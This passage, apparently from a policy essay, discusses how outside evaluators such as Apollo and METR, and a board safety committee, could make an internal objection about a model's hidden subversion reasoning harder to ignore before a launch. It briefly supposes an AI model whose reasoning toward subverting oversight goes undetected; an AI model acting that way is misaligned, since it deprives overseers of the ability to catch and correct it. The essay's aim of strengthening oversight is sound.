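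Advice from outside can still make an objection harder to ignore. If Apollo reports that people can't reliably detect the reasoning behind subversion, the chief executive can no longer dismiss the worry as one employee's temperament. If the finding is public, customers, regulators and lawyers can ask what he did about it. Apollo could also find that the researcher who objected was wrong, which would make it harder for her to delay the next model on the same grounds.

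A four-month evaluation like Apollo's would come too late for a launch on the 14th, although its reports could affect later models. An assessor already inside the company, with the access METR has at Anthropic, could read several hundred records in a few days and give the chief executive a short opinion before he decides.

Directors should also receive that opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and executives see full audit reports even when the public gets a redacted version. The safety committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release, so it could act on an outsider's finding even if the chief executive had rejected it. OpenAI could promise to send the committee every assessor's unredacted report before a major launch. This would not require a new law or give any outsider a veto.
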